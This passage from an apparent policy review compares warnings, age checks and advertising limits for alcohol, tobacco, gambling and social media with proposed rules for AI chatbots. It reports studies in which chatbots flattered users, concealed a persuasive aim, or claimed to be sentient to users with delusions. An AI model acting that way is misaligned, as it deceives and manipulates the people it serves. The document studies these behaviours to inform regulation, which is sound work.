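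Earlier research was less favourable. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* summarises previous reviews, which found little sign that warnings changed how much people drank, though some found changes in intentions. In *Impacts of alcohol health warning labels in a real-world setting*, Kokole, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) describe their plan for a randomised trial among supermarket customers in Barcelona. This may be a better test, because randomisation would keep local trends from distorting the results.

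Ireland was due to be the first country to require cancer warnings on all alcohol. The labels will list the product's calories and grams of alcohol and warn about liver disease, fatal cancers and drinking during pregnancy, according to The Journal, a Dublin news site. The government signed the rules in 2023 and gave businesses until 22 May 2026 to comply.

Ireland has postponed its alcohol labelling rules from May 2026 to 2028. *Alcohol labelling*, a timeline by the campaign group Alcohol Action Ireland, records that the industry body Drinks Ireland met the prime minister on 11 April 2025 to ask for a delay. Between April and mid-July, the health minister repeated the commitment to May 2026 in 23 parliamentary answers. Then the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, said the labels would have to wait because of President Trump's threatened tariffs. Doctors called the delay a "serious threat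 to public health" (The Irish Times, *‘A serious threat to public health’*, 2025). The health minister signed the postponement on 3 September 2025 (*Public Health (Alcohol) (Labelling) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*), and the national health service, the HSE, gives the new start date as 3 September 2028.

In both places the industry fought specific statements about cancer. Chatbot companies have much less reason to fight a notice that their chatbot is an AI, since hardly any customers will leave because of it. A company that accepts a label without complaint probably doesn't expect to lose many users over it.

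### The slogan "When the fun stops, stop"

From 2014 to 2021, British gambling companies mainly used a warning of their own: "When the fun stops, stop." It appeared in betting-shop windows, on websites and in television advertisements. The slogan doesn't mention any risk, and gamblers have to decide for themselves when the fun has stopped, which is hard for someone trying to win back losses.

*What is known about population level programs designed to address gambling-related harm* summarises three experiments in which British gamblers could bet real money with or without the slogan on screen. None found that the slogan reduced betting. In the first, on football, people who saw it placed 41.3% of the bets available to them, against 37.8% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, on roulette, people who saw a yellow version of the slogan bet 3.64%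 more of their available money than people who saw none. The margin of error extended down to zero, so this is weak evidence that the slogan increased betting. The third, also on football, found no difference.

Australia has stopped letting the industry write its own messages, and Britain has decided to do the same. This may not solve the problem, because an independent author can write a message that is just as vague.

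Messages about a gambler's own losses look more promising. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers play simulated roulette, rigged so that everyone lost. Pop-ups about what the player had spent reduced later bets, while generic warnings did no better than neutral messages. The players bet play money, so the result is only weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern. A message about the player's own money, shown just before the next bet, gives them a reason to stop that they may not have been thinking about.

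### The first social media warnings

Minnesota, California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require mental health warnings on social media. The idea had gained support a year earlier, when the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, called for such labels and cited tobacco as a precedent.

Minnesota's law, due to take effect in July 2026, requires social media platforms to show a warning every time anyone opens them, and the user must acknowledge it to continue. From January 2027, California's law will require platforms to show minors a warning when they first open the platform each day, again after three hours of use, and every hour after that. New York's law requires platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to warn young users when they first encounter one and periodically afterwards.

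Nobody yet knows whether these warnings reduce use or harm, and trade groups are challenging warnings of this kind in court as compelled speech. Users seem most likely to start ignoring Minnesota's version, because many people open social media dozens of times a day and will soon dismiss the same screen without reading it, as they do with cookie notices. California's later warnings are better timed, since they appear once a teenager has spent three hours on a platform. Even if nobody reads them, the interruption could annoy some users into closing the app.

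### Telling people that a chatbot is an AI

The state chatbot laws differ in how often the notice must appear. Tobey and colleagues explain that some require it only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent notices during long conversations, often with stricter rules for minors. Washington also requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human. Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert* that New York requires a reminder at least every three hours, including a statement that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion". California's similar rule focuses on minors. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

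Two large experiments suggest that merely telling adults they are talking to an AI has almost no effect on them. In one, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to support it. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

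The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group said so afterwards, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested the notice in a setting closer to emotional support. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict with someone in their lives, and the chatbot always took their side. Some saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how cared for they felt, how right they thought they had been, or whether they meant to make amends.

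People who grow attached to chatbots usually know that they are talking to a machine. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions in which users found their conversations emotionally significant while knowing that the chatbot was artificial.

### Whether reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue that repeatedly reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may be harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their commentary, published in February 2026.

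Reminding users that they are talking to a machine could make them more attached to it. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could therefore encourage them to disclose more, and confiding tends to deepen the sense of closeness.

The second concerns distress. Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't a person may make someone who feels it is their only support feel even more alone. The two researchers fear that, in the worst case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. One young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

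Supporters of reminders can reasonably reply that both dangers are hypothetical. No trial has shown that reminders make isolated people more attached or more distressed, and a single message can't show that a reminder would have made that young person's situation worse. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and call for research on wording and timing.

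The two experiments also don't cover everyone the laws protect. Both recruited adults through an online research panel for one short conversation. A young child, or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode, may be less sure whether they are talking to a person or an AI. A label does make a difference when people can't tell. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a message made people feel less heard once they knew an AI had written it.

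Someone can know that a chatbot is an AI and still believe that it is conscious and loves them, so the usual notice does not correct this false belief. Moore and colleagues examined the chat logs of users with delusions and found that chatbots often presented themselves as sentient. New York's statement about human emotion at least contradicts the belief, but it would do more good if the chatbot did not claim to have feelings elsewhere in the conversation.

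A notice at the start of a conversation and a ban on claiming to be human are worth having as rules against deception. They cost almost nothing, and the objection about distress hardly applies to them. Reminders in the middle of a conversation are harder to defend. At three-hour intervals, they reach only people in very long conversations, who may be both the most dependent users and the ones most hurt by the message. A reminder could also appear while someone is describing a plan to kill themselves. A legislature that wants reminders should at least let the crisis protocol override them and ask for a trial before making them more frequent.

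### Warning people about what a chatbot may do

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested real warnings. One banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Another added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both made people trust the chatbot a little less and think it less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. People also said they were slightly less likely to use it again, which could help a little with dependence if they did use it less.

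Neither warning banner clearly reduced the chatbot's influence. People who saw one were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise, as people who saw none. A small benefit is still possible, of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. The warnings also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt. This may be why they had no clear effect, since people can enjoy hearing that a row was the other person's fault even from a friend they consider biased.

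Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its aim. This group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Its participants also argued back more and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly.

Several things could explain why this disclosure worked and the sycophancy warning didn't. The disclosure described what the chatbot was about to do, while the warning described what it might do. The disclosure also revealed a hidden purpose, which people tend to resent. And people probably find it easier to discount a stranger's case for a tax than a flattering account of their own behaviour.

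A companion app could carry a similar disclosure if its maker had told the chatbot to discourage users from leaving or steer them towards a paid subscription. Users would then learn something they couldn't have guessed from the conversation. But much of what makes chatbots agreeable comes from training on users' ratings, so there may be no instruction to publish. Companies would also write these disclosures themselves, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want them to be binding and open to audit.

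### Warnings triggered by the conversation

A fixed label has to suit every conversation, so it tends to be vague. A better label would name a specific risk and appear when that risk arises, as with the roulette pop-ups about the player's own losses. This approach suits chatbots better than bottles or cigarette packets, because software can read the conversation and choose the warning.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built such a system as a browser extension for ChatGPT and Claude (*Safety Nudges*, 2026). After each reply, an AI model, by default from a different company, checks the exchange for fourteen kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and claims to human feelings. If it finds one, a small coloured tag appears under the reply. The user can click the tag to read an explanation, and the extension highlights the passage that caused the warning.

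The researchers tested the extension on 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks, hiding its warnings in the first week and showing them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said it had made them more aware of possible harms, and they rated chatbots' answers as somewhat less reliable than before. Their behaviour changed much less. They challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for sources after 10.8% of flagged replies when the warnings were visible and 8.7% when they were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants earned up to $40 for giving feedback on the warnings, so they probably gave them more attention than ordinary users would.

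Users may also read the absence of a triggered warning as approval, a problem that fixed labels mostly avoid. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". In the second week people reported seeking out other viewpoints less often than before, perhaps because they left the checking to the extension. Relying on warnings in this way would be dangerous if the system missed a reply that encouraged self-harm.

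The extension flagged about 43% of all replies, mostly for minor problems, and users will soon ignore warnings that common. Users found about 80% of the warnings about overconfidence and about medical or legal advice helpful, but only 58% of those about flattery and 42% of those about human-like claims. The last two kinds are the most relevant to emotional dependence. Those warnings may have been less accurate, or users may not have wanted to hear them. The study can't show how people in distress would react, because only one of roughly 1,100 conversations was mainly about mental health.

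A triggered warning also requires someone to monitor private conversations. The extension sent them to a second AI company, and many people who confide in a chatbot would refuse to allow that. If the chatbot's maker monitored them instead, fewer companies would see the conversations, but the maker would decide when to warn users about its own product.

Fixed labels therefore suit facts that are always true and that users may not know, such as that chatbot conversations lack the legal confidentiality a therapist must provide. Triggered warnings suit a few serious situations that software can recognise fairly reliably, such as a chatbot supporting a user's decision to stop taking medication. Showing these warnings rarely would help people keep noticing them.

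Tests of either kind should measure what people do, because people's own accounts of a label's effect are unreliable. When Todkar asked people how much a disclaimer had influenced them, those who hadn't seen one gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.40 for the most effective version. Better measures would be whether users stopped taking their medication, contacted a friend or doctor, or made up with someone they had argued with.

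Such tests should be much easier for chatbots than they were in Yukon, where researchers had to stick labels on about 300,000 containers. A chatbot company can show different warnings to randomly chosen users and follow the results for months. Legislatures could require those trials, publish the results and let a regulator change the wording when a warning fails, instead of writing one fixed warning into the statute.

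## Age limits and age checks

An age limit bars sellers from supplying children and leaves adults free to buy. People dispute age limits less than any other restriction. Someone who thinks adults should be free to drink or gamble rarely thinks the same of a 12-year-old, who is worse at weighing distant risks. Habits also start early, and most adult smokers began in their teens. Politicians find age limits easy to support. GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 1709* (2026) records that California's Assembly gave final approval to a social media law for under-16s by 78 votes to 0.

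Age limits become contentious when someone has to enforce them. A shop assistant can look at customers and ask for identification only when in doubt. An online company can't see its customers, so it has to check everyone's age to find the children, and it will misjudge some people's ages.

### Drinking, smoking and betting

In 1984 the US Congress threatened to withhold highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. A 2001 review for a US public health task force found that raising the drinking age typically cut crashes in the affected age group by about 16%. The federal road safety agency estimates that the higher age saved almost 32,000 lives between 1975 and 2017.

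In 2009, the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin studied the effect of the drinking age by comparing Americans just under 21 with those just over it, who differ in little except their right to buy alcohol. At the 21st birthday, the number of days on which people drank rose by 21% and deaths rose by 9%, mainly because of road crashes, suicides and causes directly linked to alcohol. Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum questioned the case for the federal law in a study published the same year. They found that the benefit of a higher drinking age came mostly from states that had raised it before Congress pressed them to, and that it faded even in those states.

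Many Americans drink before they turn 21, but the age limit can still save lives. Teenagers who find alcohol harder to get drink less, which leads to fewer crashes.

The evidence on tobacco is similar, but there is less of it. Needham, a town near Boston, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of its high-school pupils who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7%, while in neighbouring towns it fell from 15% to 12%. Teenagers often get cigarettes from slightly older friends, and a 15-year-old knows more 18-year-olds than 21-year-olds. Congress set the age at 21 nationwide in 2019.

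Britain has gone further with a law that bans shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The minimum age will in effect rise by a year every year. There are no results yet, since the oldest people the law covers turn 18 in January 2027. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it before it took effect.

Online gambling is closer to chatbots, because the seller never meets the customer. British betting companies used to have 72 hours to check a new customer's age, and a child could gamble in the meantime. Since May 2019 the Gambling Commission has required them to check before the customer deposits money or places a bet. A child can still use a parent's account, but can no longer open one and gamble before the check. Customers accept the check partly because a betting company needs their name and bank details anyway. Most people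 use chatbots for free and under any name they like, so the same check would require them to give personal details they don't give now.

### Australia's under-16 rule

The most informative recent example is Australia, which has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025. The regulator, eSafety, has focused on ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, but a court can fine a company up to A$54.6 million, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*.

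eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and had blocked more than 300,000 others by March. These figures don't show how many children lost access, because a child may have several accounts, some of them long abandoned.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better idea. It followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the rule took effect until about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch YouTube and some other platforms without logging in. About three in five used social media at least daily, both before and after.

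The survey had no comparison group outside Australia, so it can't show exactly what the rule achieved. Other surveys also found that most children were still online. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study in which 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds still used social media after six months. A commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) put the figure for under-16s at 78%.

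Most of the children who kept their accounts did not need tricks to do so. Of these 357 children, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said that a check had got their age wrong. Another 12% had used tricks such as make-up or someone else's identity card, and 7.4% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Children could give more than one reason. These answers point to weak enforcement by the platforms more than to determined evasion, though evasion would probably increase if enforcement became stricter.

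Some platforms also let children repeat a check until they passed. Rintoul reports in *No tech platforms fined under Aussie under-16 social media ban* that one app allowed 24 attempts a day. Suppose a face scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old 5% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once in 24 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Repeated scans of the same face are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a child can change the lighting or put on make-up between attempts.

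By mid-August 2026, Australia had fined nobody under its social media age ban. The regulator, eSafety, had not yet begun penalty proceedings, although its head said enforcement action was likely (MLex, 2026). eSafety can't issue a fine itself and has to prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps. In June the government announced a plan to double the maximum penalty and give eSafety more power to demand evidence (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). Reddit and a rights group have challenged the ban in Australia's High Court, which heard both cases in November (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

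iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended its rule by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. That is a fair reply to the claim that evasion makes a limit useless. But the drinking age worked by reducing how much young people drank, while Australian children reported using social media as often as before. Most also noticed little change in their well-being or offline activities. If the rule helps, the first sign may be a change in what children regard as normal. The share who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, which could eventually make it easier for a teenager to stay off it.

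That kind of help matters less for chatbots. Teenagers mostly use them alone, so parents can restrict them without waiting for other parents to do the same. Australian children's use of chatbots also did not change significantly, so there was no sign that they had replaced social media with AI.

### California's retreat from a ban

California's bill, AB 1709, originally copied Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, and the ban was still in the bill in April 2026 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1709*, 2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied for changes, welcomed the final version because it targets "addictive" features and lets teenagers stay on social media. The governor signed it on 10 September.

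The Electronic Frontier Foundation continued to call the bill a ban in Deeplinks' *Amending AB 1709 Doesn’t Fix It* (2026). Whether it amounts to one depends on how companies respond. A platform that can easily drop the features may keep its younger users, while one built around the features may find it cheaper to exclude those users. Either way, the company must know which users are under 16. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that Meta had already agreed to similar changes in a settlement, so large platforms will probably adapt.

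### How a company establishes someone's age

Age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, usually starts with self-declaration, where the user enters a date of birth or ticks a box. This is free and reveals almost nothing about the user, but it only stops children who answer honestly or don't know which answer would give them access. From January 2027, California will require devices to send apps the user's age group. A parent can enter the child's age when setting up a phone, which is an improvement on self-declaration if the parent does it and the child doesn't use another device.

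A company can estimate age from behaviour. It trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows, and the model looks for patterns that distinguish teenagers from adults. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an account that is inactive during school hours, which probably belongs to a pupil. Meta's system also looks for cues such as height and bone structure in the photos people post. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the company needs enough activity to judge from, so the method works badly on new accounts.

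If the estimate is uncertain, the company may ask for a selfie or a short video. Software then estimates age from the face without needing to identify the person. The US standards agency, NIST, tested six such systems in 2024 on a large set of visa photos, and the best was wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not to reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Errors were usually larger for women's faces. British shops have the same difficulty when selling alcohol, so many ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. An online service can likewise use a face scan to pass only people who look well over 18, and ask the rest for a document.

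A document check compares an official identity card with the person's face. It is the most accurate age check, though a child can borrow a card and some adults don't have one. Whoever runs the check also gets a copy of the user's identity document. Companies therefore tend to use it last, when a user appeals because an earlier check got their age wrong.

Companies rarely promise a particular error rate for age checks. Meta did so in its settlement with most American states over harm to young users, which a federal judge entered as a consent judgment on 26 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. Section II.A limits the share of minors that each age-check method may misclassify as adults, with looser limits for methods Meta develops itself than for those it buys.

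| Method | Deadline | Limit for ages 13–15 | Limit for ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

These limits exclude deliberate evasion, so a 15-year-old who passes with her sister's identity card doesn't count as an error. Meta must separately limit repeated attempts and watch for adult accounts whose activity resembles a teenager's, and it must test its methods every year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) points out that the agreement sets no limit on the share of adults whom Meta mistakes for minors; those adults can only appeal.

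### What an error rate means for 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who are minors and 90 million who are adults, and its age check misclassifies 5% of each group. The check correctly restricts 9.5 million minors and misses 500,000. It also wrongly restricts 4.5 million adults. Adults then make up nearly a third of the people in the restricted version, even though the check classifies 95% of users correctly.

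The Meta limits would allow a similar number of missed minors. If 6 million of the 10 million were aged 13 to 15 and the rest were 16 or 17, the limits for commercial methods would allow 580,000 misses, with 180,000 in the younger group and 400,000 in the older.

An age-estimation model usually produces a probability that the user is a minor, and the company sets the threshold above which restrictions apply. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults. The error rates below are invented, but real systems have the same trade-off.

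| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|
| High (misses 15% of minors, restricts 1% of adults) | 1.5 million | 0.9 million |
| Middle (5% each way) | 0.5 million | 4.5 million |
| Low (misses 2% of minors, restricts 15% of adults) | 0.2 million | 13.5 million |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle restricts a million more minors and 3.6 million more adults. Lowering it from middle to low restricts only 300,000 more minors but another 9 million adults, or 30 adults for each extra minor. At the low threshold, the restricted users include more adults than minors.

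Appeals reduce the damage, but they require adults to hand over personal information. If 80% of the 4.5 million wrongly restricted adults in the middle case appealed successfully, 3.6 million would have had to supply a selfie or an identity document, and 900,000 would remain restricted. Some groups of adults would be misjudged more often than others. Many of those misjudged would be 18 to 20, and others might be teachers or parents who ask a chatbot about homework.

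The right threshold for restricting a user depends on what the restriction does. If the restricted version only refuses sexual role play and takes more care over self-harm, most adults placed in it by mistake lose little, so a low threshold makes sense. But if the company shuts restricted users out altogether, every adult it misclassifies loses access to the whole product.

### What AI companies and lawmakers have chosen

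In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT, using signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active and the age they gave. Users whom the system takes for minors, or whose age it is unsure about, get a teen version with tighter limits on content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. Adults can get out of the teen version by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. A fairly low threshold for restricting users, combined with a way to appeal, suits a product whose teen version can still help with most tasks.

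In November 2025, after lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and injuries, Character.AI barred under-18s from its main product, open-ended conversations with its characters. They can still use other features, such as making videos and stories. Like OpenAI, the company combines its own age estimates with outside checks, but an adult it mistakes for a minor loses access to those conversations.

Laws differ in how much they require companies to find out about users' ages. California's chatbot law, in force since January 2026, gives extra protections only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, so operators have little reason to check. Colorado and Georgia will require operators to estimate age when their laws take effect in 2027. Operators there will no longer benefit from not knowing, but the requirement will do little unless someone measures the errors in those estimates, as the Meta settlement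 requires.

The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would go much further. In its original form, it would require every chatbot user to have an account and verify their age with more than a typed date of birth, and it would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors. Another Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use companions with a parent's consent.

Requiring an account would close a gap that Australia left open. ChatGPT has offered a version without a login since 2024, and a company can't learn much about someone's habits from one anonymous conversation. But with an account requirement, adults as well as children could no longer ask a chatbot an embarrassing question without signing in.

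### Exclusion or a safer version

Excluding minors is easier to explain and check than requiring a safe teen version. A regulator can test whether a 14-year-old can open an account, but judging a teen version's safety means examining its behavior across thousands of possible conversations. Exclusion also doesn't require trusting a company that may profit from teenagers' attachment. Companions handled simulated teenage crises much worse than assistants did, so keeping minors off companions would avoid a known weakness.

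But excluded teenagers don't necessarily stop, and their parents may not know. In Australia, among parents whose child had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the rule to 33.3% three months after. Hidden chatbot use could be dangerous. A 15-year-old who poses as an adult gets the adult version, and if she talks about suicide, no parent or safeguard designed for minors is likely to notice. A teen version gives her less reason to lie, if it is useful enough for her to keep using it.

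Teenagers also lose more when they are barred from a general-purpose assistant, which also helps with chemistry homework, than when they are barred from a romantic companion. Minors should probably lose access to products built around a romantic or sexual relationship and get a safer version of everything else. The evidence for this division is indirect because the trials of chatbots mostly recruited adults, but the division limits what teenagers lose if the fears turn out to be exaggerated.

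Neither approach protects young adults. Psychotic illness often begins in the late teens or twenties, and in one of the cases where doctors described a chatbot complicating treatment, the patient was 19. Adults under 30 are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. The drinking age of 21 covers some of the years of highest risk on the roads, but an age limit of 18 on chatbots would stop protecting people just as some serious mental illnesses usually begin. The adult version therefore also needs safeguards for people with those illnesses.

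### The privacy objection

The main objection to age checks is that they affect everyone. To find the 10 million minors, a company has to assess the 90 million adults as well. EFF argues that Meta's checks threaten anonymity for all users and offer adults nothing in return. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly warned of "invasive age assurance", as Fortune (2026) reports. (Whether American states may require such checks is a question of free speech law.)

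Supporters can reply that most users need not hand over anything new, because companies can estimate age from behavioural data they already hold and ask for a selfie or a document only in doubtful cases. An outside checker can tell the company that a user is over 18 without passing on a name. The law can also require deletion. Meta must, with some exceptions, delete data collected solely for age checks once it has established the user's age, and it may not use any retained data for advertising.

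EFF considers that reply inadequate because the agreement allows an undefined "reasonable period" for deletion and lets Meta keep some records for up to 90 days. A breach at an outside contractor for Discord, a messaging platform, illustrates the risk. Discord disclosed in October 2025 that hackers may have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal against a decision about their age.

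Such a leak would be worse for a chatbot's users. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an affair or a suicide attempt has more to fear from attaching a passport to the account than someone who posts holiday photos, and may stop confiding in it or never start. A company that estimates age from conversations also has to analyse intimate messages, although a crisis protocol already requires some of that. The safest arrangement would be for an outside checker to see the document but never the conversations, and to report only whether the user is an adult. A teen version acceptable to most adults would also help, since fewer adults wrongly placed in it would need to appeal.

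## Limits on advertising and health claims

Governments limit advertising because it recruits people who might never have used a product and misleads existing users about the risks. To reduce recruitment, governments ban even truthful advertisements, often starting with one medium, such as television. To prevent deception, they let companies advertise but forbid certain claims or require companies to prove them first. The world tobacco treaty takes both approaches. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* explains that Article 13 of the treaty calls for a broad ban on promotion and separately prohibits any promotion that gives a false impression of the health effects.

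### What tobacco advertising bans achieved

Saad and colleagues pooled 16 studies of tobacco advertising bans, with about half a million participants. According to BMJ Group, the bans were linked to 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. A 20% fall in the odds is a slightly smaller fall in the number of smokers. For example, if 25% of adults smoke, cutting the odds by 20% would lower that to about 21%. The bans had no clear link with quitting, though only three studies looked at it.

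Many researchers believe a ban works only if it covers nearly every kind of promotion. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, studied 22 rich countries and found that comprehensive bans reduced smoking by about 6%, while limited bans did little. If a government bans only television advertising, companies can spend the money on magazines, sponsorship, shop displays or discounts. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* points out that advertising in the remaining media may sell less per dollar, but a company can make up for this by spending more.

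After Mexico partially banned tobacco advertising in 2008, tobacco companies moved their marketing from outdoor advertisements to shops, direct promotions and sponsored events, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decrease Tobacco Use* (2026). The group also cites a 2016 analysis of 66 countries in which comprehensive bans cut consumption by 11.7% and partial bans had no significant effect.

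The campaign group's conclusion that partial bans "do not work" is too strong. Saad and colleagues found less smoking even though most of the studies they pooled covered partial bans. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* describes a study of 52 countries in which limited bans also reduced consumption. But *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* includes four earlier reviews, none of which showed a clear fall in smoking from any kind of ban. Countries that ban advertising also tend to raise taxes and restrict smoking in public, so the effects of these policies are hard to separate. Comprehensive bans probably reduce smoking by several per cent, and partial bans probably by less.

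### Alcohol codes and gambling rules

Alcohol companies in many countries write their own advertising codes. In Britain, the Portman Group, which drinks companies fund, hears complaints about the naming, packaging and promotion of drinks. It can ask shops to stop stocking a product but can't fine anyone. American distillers agreed to advertise only where at least about 72% of the expected audience was old enough to drink. An advertisement seen by 10 million people could therefore reach about 2.8 million people under 21 without breaking the code. Jonathan Noel and colleagues reviewed the research on such codes in 2017 and found that companies often broke the content rules and that young people still saw a great deal of alcohol advertising.

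Italy went furthest on gambling, with a 2018 decree that banned almost all gambling advertising and sponsorship. Betting companies got around the ban with sports news sites that carry their brand names. In 2024 Inter Milan's players began wearing the name of one such site, Betsson.sport. Italians staked about €107 billion in 2018 and about €157 billion in 2024. The increase doesn't prove that the ban failed, because the pandemic pushed gamblers online, where they tend to bet their winnings again, and stakes might have risen even more without the ban.

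British betting companies agreed in 2019 to stop advertising on television around live sport before 9 p.m. The agreement did not cover pitchside boards, shirts or social media. Researchers at the University of Bristol counted almost 11,000 gambling messages across television, radio and social media on the opening weekend of the 2023 Premier League season, and about 29,000 on the opening weekend a year later. The league's clubs agreed to remove betting brands from the front of their shirts starting in the 2026–27 season, but they can still put them on sleeves.

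Australian law has banned gambling advertisements during live sport before 8.30 p.m. since 2018. The country's communications regulator found that the total number of gambling spots on television and radio rose afterwards. In 2023 a parliamentary committee recommended phasing out all advertising for online gambling over three years. British and Australian experience suggests that companies will keep advertising wherever the rules allow, whether the industry or the government wrote those rules.

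### Advertising for chatbots

An advertising ban would do little to limit the use of general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). It grew mostly through news coverage and word of mouth. Google and Microsoft can put a chatbot in front of people by adding it to a search engine or an office program. A ban might even protect ChatGPT from safer competitors that are not yet well known.

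AI companions have more to gain from advertising, because they need to persuade people to want an artificial friend. In 2025 Friend, a company that sells an AI pendant, covered the New York subway with posters, one of which promised never to bail on dinner plans. That isn't a health claim, and it may not even be false. It does invite lonely people to compare their friends with a machine that is always free. Tobacco rules would deal with this by banning the posters. (American free speech law would make that difficult.)

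A complete ban on advertising companion chatbots is hard to justify when nobody has shown that they harm the average user. A narrower rule could forbid companies from aiming ads for companions at minors or presenting a chatbot as a replacement for friends or treatment. The rule would have to cover paid influencers and app-store listings as well as posters, or companies would move their advertising to whichever of these it left out.

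### How advertisements in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October the ads had spread to 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI doesn't show them to accounts it believes belong to under-18s. People who don't log in may see advertisements that OpenAI considers suitable for all ages, so a 14-year-old without an account could still see some. Free users can opt out of advertisements, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation.

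Advertisements in ChatGPT appear below the answer and are labelled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI chooses them. One system searches for advertisements using queries drawn from the conversation, and a language model also suggests candidates based on the conversation. OpenAI then ranks the candidates using signals including relevance and the advertiser's bid. If a user has left personalisation on, OpenAI can also use past chats and what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Even with personalisation off, OpenAI still uses the current conversation.

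Advertisers don't see conversations with ChatGPT and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI says advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers either.

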